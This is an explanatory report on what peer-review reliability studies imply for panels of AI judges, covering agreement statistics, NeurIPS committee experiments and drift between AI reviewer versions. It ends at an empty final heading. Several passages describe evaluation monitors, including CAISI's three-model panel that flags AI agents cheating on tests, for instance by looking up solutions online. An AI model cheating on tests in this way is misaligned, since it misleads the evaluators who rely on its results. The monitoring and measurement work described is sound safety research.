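# What peer review reliability studies imply for panels of AI judges

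## What do peer review and panels of AI judges have in common, and how is reliability measured?

In peer review, journals, conferences and funders ask other researchers to judge scientific work before deciding whether to accept it. Several reviewers usually read the same paper. They often disagree, and nobody has a list of correct verdicts to check them against. Researchers have studied this disagreement for decades.

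Some AI evaluation is now organized like peer review. AI developers and testers use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to grade what other AI systems produce, because there is far more of it than people can read. One model can misjudge, so some testers give the same work to several models and combine the results. In this report, a *judge* is any person or AI model that scores, compares or flags a piece of work, and a *reviewer* is a judge of scientific papers. An *item* is the piece of work being judged, and a *panel* is a group of judges whose verdicts on one item are combined into a single verdict.

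### How a conference decides on a paper

In its handbook, the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) asks each reviewer for a written assessment, ratings from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and a rating from 1 to 5 of their own confidence. The authors then reply in writing. They may report new results but may not revise the paper. Reviewers then discuss the paper, first with the authors and then without them. During this discussion, reviewers read each other's assessments and can change their own.

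An area chair, a researcher responsible for a batch of papers, makes the decision with a more senior colleague, without using a formula. NeurIPS tells chairs to look at the comments more than the scores, and warns that a confidence rating may mostly reflect a reviewer's personality. A chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers must write a justification as thorough as a full review. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the chairs' judgment about how to synthesise reviews "largely determines our program".

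### How a panel of AI judges works

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs tests in which AI agents write code or attack practice computer systems. Some agents cheat, for instance by looking up the solution online, and the staff could not read every record to find them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the panel of three models they built to help with this review. Each model receives the same prompt, which contains a rubric of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what does and does not count, the record of the agent's messages and actions, and notes on the intended solution. Each model returns the kinds of cheating it has found, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. An average confidence of 5 or more counts as a detection.

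In CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, staff explain that they averaged the judgments of three models to get a more graded measure of confidence and to reduce the effect of an occasional false alarm or miss by a single model. Disagreements between the models had also shown staff which rules were unclear while they were developing the rubric. People at CAISI checked every case of successful cheating that they reported.

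Other testers rely on a single AI judge. Anthropic has used the Petri toolbox in its safety assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model simulates situations that might lead the new model to deceive or to help with something harmful, and another model scores the resulting records. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one model read agents' records and label cheating. AISI staff tested this monitor against cheating that people had found by hand. They treat the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can still miss cases.

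With more than one judge, someone has to choose a *combining rule*, the procedure that turns several verdicts into one. The choice can matter a lot. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, asked three models whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published rules of behaviour. On the questions that divided the five models most, a majority of the judges found all five answers problematic 9.7% of the time. With the same verdicts, the figure was 49.4% when an objection from any one judge was enough.

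### What a score is made of

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs sent about a tenth of that year's submissions to two separate committees, to see whether they would reach the same decisions. Returning to the data seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, who had been those chairs, split every review score into three parts:

score = quality of the item + the judge's offset + individual error

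The offset is a judge's general harshness or leniency, which is the same on every item. Individual error is whatever else makes a judge's view of a particular item differ from the other judges' views, and it can come from differences in expertise or taste as well as from mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence fitted the model to about 6,000 scores on a ten-point scale and estimated how much each part contributed to the variance, the average squared distance of scores from their mean. Quality contributed 1.28, offsets 0.24 and individual error 1.27. With the offsets removed, individual error accounted for about half of the remaining variance.

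Offsets (a judge's consistent harshness or leniency) affect peer review and AI panels differently. A NeurIPS reviewer in 2014 read at most five papers, so a paper could score lower just because it was assigned harsh reviewers. AI judges usually score every item. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how well AI agents respond to a break-in on a computer network, averages the scores of three models from different developers. The GPT judge was the strictest and the other two scored slightly above the average, but each judge scored every agent, so these differences did not affect the ranking. Offsets matter more with a fixed cut-off like the one at CAISI. If all the judges on a panel are a little quick to suspect cheating, more records exceed the cut-off.

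The word "quality" in the equation deserves some suspicion. Cortes and Lawrence define that term as the part of the score common to all the reviewers. Suppose every reviewer is too impressed by difficult mathematics. The undeserved credit is common to them all, so the model files it under quality. To keep the two apart, the equation needs another term:

score = quality + shared error + offset + individual error

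Shared error belongs to the item, as quality does, and pushes all the judges' scores on that item in the same direction. Agreement between judges cannot separate the two because the scores contain information only about their sum. If a paper's quality were one point lower and its shared error one point higher, every score would be the same. Separating them requires information from outside the panel, such as an *answer key* (verdicts that one has good reason to treat as correct) or a later outcome.

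### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how far judges of the same item agree beyond chance. *Validity* is how far their verdicts track the quality they are supposed to measure. Cortes and Lawrence illustrate reliability without validity with two committees that accept papers according to the number of references. The committees would agree with each other, but their decisions would not be correct.

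An AI judge can be consistent and still biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models that had to pick the better of two answers. They measured how often a judge gave the same verdict when it saw the same pair again. They also showed each pair in both orders, so that an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. Two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95. Yet Qwen favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons. Asking the same model again doesn't correct this kind of bias, because every repetition has it.

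Low reliability limits validity. In the score model, leaving offsets aside, the correlation between a score and true quality cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, because a score that is mostly noise cannot track anything well. High reliability, however, does not guarantee any minimum validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that, as it defines the two properties for AI judges, neither bounds the other. It also reports that judges blind to the property being tested still reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public test sets. Agreement with an answer key is better evidence of validity than agreement within a panel, but someone has to check that the key's labels depend on the property being tested.

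### The agreement coefficients

Studies of judges report agreement in several ways, and the numbers are not interchangeable.

*Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two judges' scores rise and fall together. It ignores constant offsets, so if one reviewer always scores two points below another, their scores still correlate perfectly.

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items. With the NeurIPS figures, it is 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27) = 0.46 if offsets count as disagreement, and 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50 if they are removed first.

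Any coefficient of this sort depends on the items as well as on the judges. If the same reviewers rate papers that are all about equally good, the share of variance due to the papers drops, even though the reviewers are no worse at judging. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how large this effect can be for a related coefficient, which measures whether the lines of a checklist rank answers consistently. The coefficient was 0.522 for short science answers marked by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.523 for perfect marks on the same answers. In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 only by changing how widely the answers varied.

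*Cohen's kappa* is for verdicts in categories, such as accept and reject. It compares the agreement between two judges with the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each judge uses each verdict:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two NeurIPS committees of 2014 make a convenient example. They both completed their reviews of 166 papers.

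| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The two committees agreed on 22 + 101 = 123 papers, or 74%. But both rejected most papers, so they would have agreed often even if they had chosen at random. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers (25.9%) and Committee 2 accepted 44 (26.5%). If they had chosen at random at those rates, both would have accepted 0.259 × 0.265 = 6.9% of papers and both would have rejected 0.741 × 0.735 = 54.5%, which makes 61.3% agreement by chance. Kappa is then (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33, which means their agreement was a third of the way from chance to perfect.

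Fleiss' kappa is the version of kappa used for three or more judges. Zhang and colleagues report a value of 0.42 for the three models that judged compliance with OpenAI's rules, and each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time.

Kappa can be low even when judges almost always agree, if nearly every item gets the same verdict. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three law students check whether AI-written analyses of human rights cases contained each of four required steps. The students agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. Almost every step was present, so the agreement expected by chance was already about 96%, which left little room to do better. Panels that look for rare misconduct in AI agents will often have the same problem, so a low kappa alongside high raw agreement is a poor measure of how carefully their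 judges worked.

A gap between raw agreement and kappa may also have causes other than chance agreement. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human preferences in 84.9% of comparisons on one widely used test but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute such gaps to chance, but chance agreement would have to be about 69% to explain this one, and it should be nearer a third on a test with three roughly balanced verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie). The 84.9% excludes every comparison that the humans called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

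*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges and with missing scores, and on a rating scale it can count a three-point difference as worse than a one-point difference. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

### What averaging adds

Averaging several scores shrinks individual error, because one judge's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. With *k* judges, the variance due to individual error falls to one *k*-th of what it was, while whatever the judges share stays the same size. If *r* is the reliability of a single judge, the reliability of the average follows:

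reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With *r* = 0.34, a typical figure for journal reviewers, a panel of three judges has a reliability of 1.02 / 1.68 = 0.61. Seven judges reach 0.78, and it takes eight to pass 0.80 and eighteen to reach 0.90.

The formula counts everything the judges share as signal. In the NeurIPS variances without the offsets, the 1.28 that reviewers share could be all true quality, or half of it could be shared error unrelated to quality. The scores and the reliability would look the same in either case.

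| Judges | Reliability of the average | Correlation with quality, no shared error | Correlation with quality, half of the shared part is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

In the second case, a panel of any size does no better than a single judge in the first. This is a practical concern for panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the errors of nine models overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges.

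The Spearman-Brown formula also reveals a discrepancy in the NeurIPS data. Cortes and Lawrence note that their model implies a correlation of 0.50, close to the 0.55 they observed between the two committees. But 0.50 is the correlation between two single reviewers, while 0.55 is the correlation between committee averages, with at least three reviewers on each side. If single reviewers correlate at 0.50, averages of three should correlate at 0.75. The observed 0.55 instead implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.29. One possible explanation is that reviewers of the same paper discussed it and moved towards each other. That convergence would raise the model's estimate of how much scores reflect quality, but a second committee, which had its own discussion, would not reproduce it.

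By the same arithmetic, low reliability could explain why AI judges' scores correlated only weakly with people's in one study. Three AI judges and three students rated how thorough the legal analyses were, with an alpha of 0.41 among the AI judges and only 0.09 among the students. Each model's scores correlated with the students' average at 0.16 to 0.33, and Raina and colleagues conclude that the models agree on a pattern of their own rather than on what people see. That may be right, but if alpha stands in for *r*, the average of three such students has a reliability of only 0.23, and a single model has 0.41. Two measures with those reliabilities would correlate at about 0.3 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

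## How much do scientific reviewers disagree, and why?

Two reviewers of the same manuscript agree only a little more often than chance would predict. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 journal papers and conference abstracts. The average reliability of a single review was 0.34 in studies that compared scores, and the average kappa was 0.17 in those that compared verdicts such as accept and reject.

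A kappa of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.34 describe roughly the same level of agreement, because turning a score into a yes or a no loses information. If two reviewers' scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.34, and each reviewer recommends a quarter of the papers, their recommendations will have a kappa of about 0.20.

Even 0.34 is probably too high, because the larger studies found less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues report that going from 100 manuscripts to 500 lowers the expected reliability from 0.40 to 0.34. (The regression coefficients they print imply a steeper fall, to about 0.30.) They attribute this to publication bias, because a study that finds low agreement needs a larger sample to get published than one that finds high agreement. Studies that never described their rating scale also reported higher agreement, which makes their results harder to trust. When the team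 assumed that every study was measuring the same underlying reliability, which gives the large studies far more weight, the average dropped to 0.23. That assumption doesn't hold, since the results varied much more than sampling error allows, but 0.23 does show roughly what the large studies found.

### Grant proposals and the problem of a narrow range

Funding agencies keep better records than journals, and their reliability figures are similar. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. A single rating had a reliability of 0.26. Proposals typically received 2.8 ratings, and the average of those ratings had a reliability of 0.50. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found single-review reliabilities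 of 0.18 to 0.29 at four Norwegian funders. The funders used three to five reviewers per application, but would need 8 to 14 to reach 0.75, a common mark for good reliability.

The lowest agreement comes from the United States, where Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and examined 43 reviewers' ratings of 25 applications. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018) reports no agreement among the reviewers and concludes that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Slides from the same project, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), give a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 for the reviewers' individual scores.

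However, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had funded all of these proposals, some immediately and the others after a revision. The reviewers therefore saw no bad proposals and had to tell excellent ones from good ones.

With proposals this similar, reliability was bound to be low. Quality contributed 1.28 to the variance of the 2014 NeurIPS scores, and the reliability of a single review was 0.50. If quality had contributed only a tenth as much, the reliability of equally good reviewers would have been 0.128 / (0.128 + 1.27) = 0.09. Elena Erosheva and colleagues examined this effect in 2021. According to the summary of their work in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, seven earlier studies had reported reliabilities between 0.00 and 0.50 for the average of several reviewers, but several of them covered only a restricted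 range of applications, such as the top 18%. With the full range of applications from two sources, the reliability of the average was above 0.6.

Pier and colleagues' result covers only a narrow range of application quality, so it doesn't show that grant review is random at every level. It is still bad news for applicants, because funders make their hardest decisions in that range. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for poor applications, but only 33–35% of the time for those among the best.

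The range of quality also explains how the humanities could have the highest reliability in the Austrian study (0.32) and the most disagreement of any field in the Norwegian one. Mutz and colleagues estimate that differences between proposals contributed a variance of 80.6 in the humanities and 35.5 in the natural sciences, on a 100-point scale. Subtracting these from the total variances leaves a typical disagreement of about 12.5 points in the humanities and 11.6 in the natural sciences. Humanities reviewers disagreed slightly more, but the proposals they reviewed also differed more.

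Among the four Norwegian funders, reviewers for the Foundation Dam had the smallest average disagreement (0.54 points on a seven-point scale) but also the lowest reliability (0.18), because nearly all their scores were close together. Reports of good agreement in points should therefore be read with care. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, studied 24,897 proposals for European Union research grants and found a median deviation of 5.4 points out of 100, which they call good general agreement. Whether 5.4 points is good depends on how far apart the proposals were.

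### Two committees, the same papers

An author would want to know whether other reviewers would have decided differently, which none of these coefficients measures. NeurIPS has tested this twice by giving a tenth of its submissions to two committees.

In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence split the reviewers into two committees at random. They divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Area chairs knew which papers were in the experiment, but reviewers did not. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it.

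As programme chairs in 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment, which they describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They copied each selected paper, assigned it two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and divided these people at random between the two copies. This time they did not tell the reviewers or area chairs about the experiment, and authors learned of it just before they saw their reviews. A paper was accepted if either committee approved it, unless the other found a fatal flaw, as happened with four papers.

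| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepts | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepts | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.575 before discussion, 0.586 after |

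In both years, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if another committee had made the decisions. By comparison, random decisions at the 2021 acceptance rate would have changed 77% of them. Rejections were much more stable, partly because they were much more common.

The 2014 experiment was small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and 62% of the accepted papers. The 2021 experiment is more precise and shows no sign that review had become more arbitrary, although submissions had grown from 1,678 to 9,122. Its figures slightly overstate agreement because they include 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews, and these count as agreements because both copies were withdrawn. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%, and kappa is 0.31.

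Authors may also have created some disagreement that an ordinary second review would not, because some neglected the copy of their paper with the lower scores. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked them to answer both sets of reviews, but some told the chairs they would reply in detail only for the copy with the better scores. For 50 papers, authors commented on that copy alone.

On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two committees reached opposite decisions. Beygelzimer and colleagues don't say how many unanimous pairs agreed, so we can't calculate how often unanimity is misleading. Still, agreement among three or four people is clearly weaker evidence than it seems to them during the discussion.

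### How much one review tells you

The correlation between two committees' average scores also reveals how reliable a single review is. Running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards, with *R* for the reliability of an average of *k* reviews, gives

reliability of one review = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

In 2021, the average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion. If each average came from three reviews, the reliability of one review is 0.575 / (3 − 1.15) = 0.31. If each came from four, it is 0.25. Both values are consistent with the journal and grant studies. Scores given before discussion are also better for this estimate because reviewers had not yet influenced one another.

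The 2014 variances imply a reliability of 0.50, which remains the outlier because it is too high for the agreement between that year's two committees. Cortes and Lawrence's simulation also overestimates that agreement. They generated scores that were half quality and half individual opinion, gave each simulated committee three reviewers, and accepted papers at the real conference's rate. Each simulated committee accepted about 63% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with about half in the real experiment. They attribute the gap to the small sample and to what the simulation leaves out, such as discussion.

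A simpler explanation is that the simulated reviewers were too reliable. If the committees' average scores follow bell curves with the observed correlation of 0.55, and each committee accepts the top 23%, the expected overlap is 49%. For 2021, the same calculation uses a correlation of 0.586 and an acceptance rate of 22.7%. It predicts that the committees would disagree on 22% of papers and that 49% of accepted papers would change, close to the observed 23.0% and 50.6%.

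So noise in the scores can account for nearly all the inconsistency in the decisions. That much noise also means the even split between quality and individual opinion overstates how much reviewers agree. Judging by how well a second committee reproduced the scores, roughly 30% of the variance in individual review scores is common to other reviewers, and 70% is specific to the reviewer.

### Why stricter selection is more arbitrary

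Area chairs in 2021 also recommended the best papers for talks, as "orals" or "spotlights", and marked decisions that could go up or down a level. Beygelzimer and colleagues used this information to estimate what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more lenient.

| Share of papers accepted | Split decisions | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Improvement over chance |
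|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (orals and spotlights only) | 5.8% | 88.8% | 8% |
| 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 25% |
| 22.7% (actual decisions) | 23.0% | 50.6% | 35% |
| 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

As a conference gets stricter, split decisions become rarer, but only because there are fewer acceptances to disagree about. The accepted list becomes more arbitrary because of the same narrow-range problem. The papers near the top are close in quality, but the errors in their scores are as large as ever.

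Differences in scores alone don't explain the low agreement in the top row. Given a score correlation of 0.586, two committees that each chose about 27 of the 882 papers should have shared about seven, but they shared three. With numbers this small, the shortfall could be chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that choosing talks is more subjective, since chairs also consider which papers would interest a broad audience.

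### Where the disagreement comes from

Reviewers disagree mostly for reasons other than some being harsher than others. In the 2014 estimates, these differences in harshness made up only 9% of the variance in scores. When Hesselberg and colleagues removed each reviewer's general harshness or leniency from the Norwegian data, average disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement was specific to the pairing of reviewer and application.

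Reviewers may see the same weaknesses and still disagree about how much they matter. A member of Pier's team told Hamilton (2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*) that each reviewer was self-consistent, but that different reviewers had no consistent way of turning a number of weaknesses into a score. A fixed offset for each reviewer can't fully capture this, because two reviewers who are equally strict on average may give very different weight to a missing control group.

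More expertise doesn't seem to make reviewers agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that hand-picked specialists would agree more than general panel members, but found about 15% more disagreement among the specialists. Perhaps specialists notice problems that informed people disagree about, or perhaps funders send them the hardest applications. In-depth reviews, which take more time and effort, were associated with about 6% less disagreement. Both findings come from the funders' records, not from an experiment.

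After the NeurIPS 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and their senior colleagues the other committee's reviews and asked them to explain the difference. They received responses about 99 of the 203 papers with split decisions. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right. Chairs had also marked which acceptances they were willing to downgrade and which rejections they were willing to upgrade. If a marked decision counts as matching the opposite decision by the other committee, the share of split decisions drops from 23.0% to 16.0%, which also suggests that many cases were close.

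Other splits were about substance. In some, experts disagreed about how valuable a contribution was, while in others one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. Both kinds look the same in an agreement coefficient, but more careful reading would fix only the second.

Careless reviewing can't explain all of the disagreement. Co-authors know their own papers as well as anyone does, yet in a survey of that year's authors, those who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

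### Do the scores track anything?

Even if committees agreed, their decisions could still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence looked for evidence of validity in the papers' citation counts seven years later. They used the logarithm of each count so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate.

Cortes and Lawrence found no detectable relationship between average score and citations among the 414 accepted papers (the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

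That conclusion needs some qualification. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation, just as a narrow range of quality lowers reliability. If acceptance had simply followed the scores, and scores were equally informative at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply one of about 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed 0.05 is lower, but only by about two standard errors. The rejected papers also ended up in many different venues, and the better ones may have found more prominent venues, which would by itself bring them citations.

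Citations are a crude measure of quality, and reviewers weren't trying to predict them. When reviewers were asked directly whether a paper might have a major impact, their answers correlated somewhat better with citations, at 0.16 among accepted papers.

Grant scores show a similar pattern. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. A reanalysis found that this relationship came from the top 2% of scores. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, where funders usually set the cutoff, scores predicted almost nothing about later success.

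### Is some disagreement legitimate?

Some researchers think low agreement is healthy. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar, who sees too much agreement as a sign that the review process "is *not* working well", because the reviewers are too alike and some are redundant. An editor who picks a generalist and a specialist will get lower reliability than one who picks two specialists from the same school, but may well make better decisions.

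Cortes and Lawrence also argue that, since committees will inevitably make mistakes, inconsistent mistakes are fairer. If every committee makes the same mistake, a certain kind of paper will never be published, but if their mistakes differ, it has a chance somewhere else. About a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 appeared at other venues.

Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is useful but think it has to stay within limits. They compare a review to a thermometer, which is usable if its readings differ by 0.3 °C but not if they differ by 3 °C, however good the reason for the variation. If a different set of reviewers would probably reverse a funding decision, the decision depends more on who reads the application than on what is in it, even if every reviewer has a defensible point of view.

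Much of this dispute goes away once comments and scores are considered separately. It is useful for reviewers to make different comments, because one may find a broken proof that the other two missed, while little is gained if all three report only the same typo. Disagreement in scores is a problem because the average is meant to represent the opinion of the whole field, and with only three reviewers it can depend largely on who was chosen.

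### Reviewers who use AI

All of this assumes that reviewers form their opinions separately, which is becoming less true because many now consult the same few language models.

The best experiment so far took place at ICML, another machine learning conference. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared a policy that banned AI with one that let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the papers. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the team randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. The ban made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

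This is less reassuring than it seems, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using it in ways the policy prohibited. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, a detector classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. The trial therefore compared two groups that both used AI a good deal, one somewhat more than the other.

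Reviewers' errors could also have become more alike without changing the average scores. The spread of the papers' average scores is more informative. If AI had pushed a paper's reviewers towards the same errors, those errors would cancel less and the averages would spread out more. Kim and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the permissive policy, so the scores show no sign of this, at least with such a small difference in AI use.

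The written criticisms, however, are becoming more alike. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) had a language model list the problems raised in each review and match those that two reviews shared. Overlap was the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list. At ICLR, a third large machine learning conference, it rose from 12.0% in the reviews for 2026 to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews did not get shorter, but a third review raised 5.46 problems that the first two had not, down from 6.12.

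AI use is probably part of the reason. Two reviews of the same paper that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged ones. Similar wording explains little of this, since having a model polish old human reviews raised their measured overlap by only half a point. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, and Gusev can't tell whether this comes from AI use that leaves no trace in the text. The size of the overlap is less certain than the increase, because people checked how well the model listed the problems, but only other models checked its matching.

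Greater overlap between reviews could mean that AI assistance is helping reviewers catch real flaws they used to miss, or that they are repeating the same model's mistakes. If scores also start to converge, reliability will rise in either case, so a higher coefficient won't distinguish between them. Reviews from before 2023 are therefore the safer human baseline for comparison with AI judges.

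## Do AI judges agree more than human reviewers do?

Two people's scores for the same paper correlate at about 0.3. A model agrees with itself much more closely, usually giving a paper nearly the same score when it reads it twice. Different models often agree slightly better than people do about which papers are stronger, but they can disagree greatly about how many are good enough. A new version of a model can disagree just as much with the version it replaced. Agreement between models and people varies by model. The best models now meet a low standard, agreeing with people at least as well as people agree with each other.

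### One model, asked twice

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review submissions to ICLR 2027, after the human reviews had appeared but before the conference made any decisions. Each model filled in the conference's review form, which asks for a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and then estimated the paper's percentile among all submissions. Guo ran two versions of Claude Opus twice, and the percentiles from the two runs correlated at 0.87 for one version and 0.94 for the other. Human reviewers can't be tested as well this way, because they remember their first verdict when they read a paper again.

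Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, instead counted how often AI reviewers changed their ratings. Six AI reviewers rated 150 ICLR 2027 submissions twice on a six-level scale. The second rating differed from the first for 5% to 38% of papers, depending on the model and on whether it wrote a review before rating. The language models ran at low reasoning effort and might be more consistent at higher effort.

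Counting unchanged ratings overstates the reliability of a judge that hardly uses its scale. In Guo's main sample, GPT-6.1 Sol rated 23 of 24 papers a 2. A judge that gave every paper a 2 would be perfectly repeatable, but its ratings would carry no information. In the other study, Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, was one of the two most repeatable reviewers, and it rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher. The correlation between runs is a better measure because it is high only if the judge also tells papers apart.

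Repeatability also depends on keeping the prompt the same. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models review 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers under two differently worded prompts. Krippendorff's alpha between GPT-5's ratings under the two prompts was 0.76 for ICLR papers and 0.47 for NeurIPS papers. For the other four models, alpha was near zero or negative. Alpha counts a uniform shift in scores as disagreement, so some of these models may have ranked the papers similarly under both prompts but scored them all higher under one.

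### A model and its successor

Developers replace their models every few months, and a new version can rate papers much more or less generously than the last. Guo gave successive versions of Claude Opus the same papers and the same prompt, and counted a rating of 3 or 4 as an acceptance.

| Reviewer | Share of papers accepted |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
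| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

These shares come from only 22 to 24 papers per model, but larger random samples confirmed the drop. On 183 submissions, Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. On 60 submissions, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% and the later Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. In both comparisons, no paper moved from rejection to acceptance. OpenAI's models never accepted more than 29%.

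Between Opus versions, the order of the papers changed much less than the share accepted. On another 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 correlated at 0.73, but their acceptance rates were 44 points apart. The order was less stable in other product lines. The two Gemini models correlated at 0.44 on one sample and 0.77 on another, and successive versions of OpenAI's small Luna model correlated at only 0.10.

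Telling the models how strict to be didn't help. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked to match that rate in their ratings, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%.

To find out where the change came from, Guo removed the scores and any sentences about acceptance from each version's reviews, then had both versions rate all the remaining critiques. Replacing an older critique with a newer one lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini, averaged over the two versions as scorers. After Guo rewrote the critiques in a neutral format, those from the newer Opus 5.5 contained a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 from the older Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of the newer model's and 87% of the older one's. Much of the apparent harshness therefore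 comes from finding more faults, and the extra faults seem to be about as real as the others, although only another model checked them.

This kind of drift can affect any panel with a fixed cut-off. If CAISI swapped one of its three models for a newer version, the number of cheating detections could change even if the agents behaved as before. Nobody knows how large the shift would be, since Guo studied papers, not records of cheating. Relative cut-offs are steadier. When Guo took the top 30% of papers according to each version's own percentiles, the two Opus versions shared about 12 of their 17 choices on average, while the two NeurIPS committees shared about half of theirs.

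### Different models on the same paper

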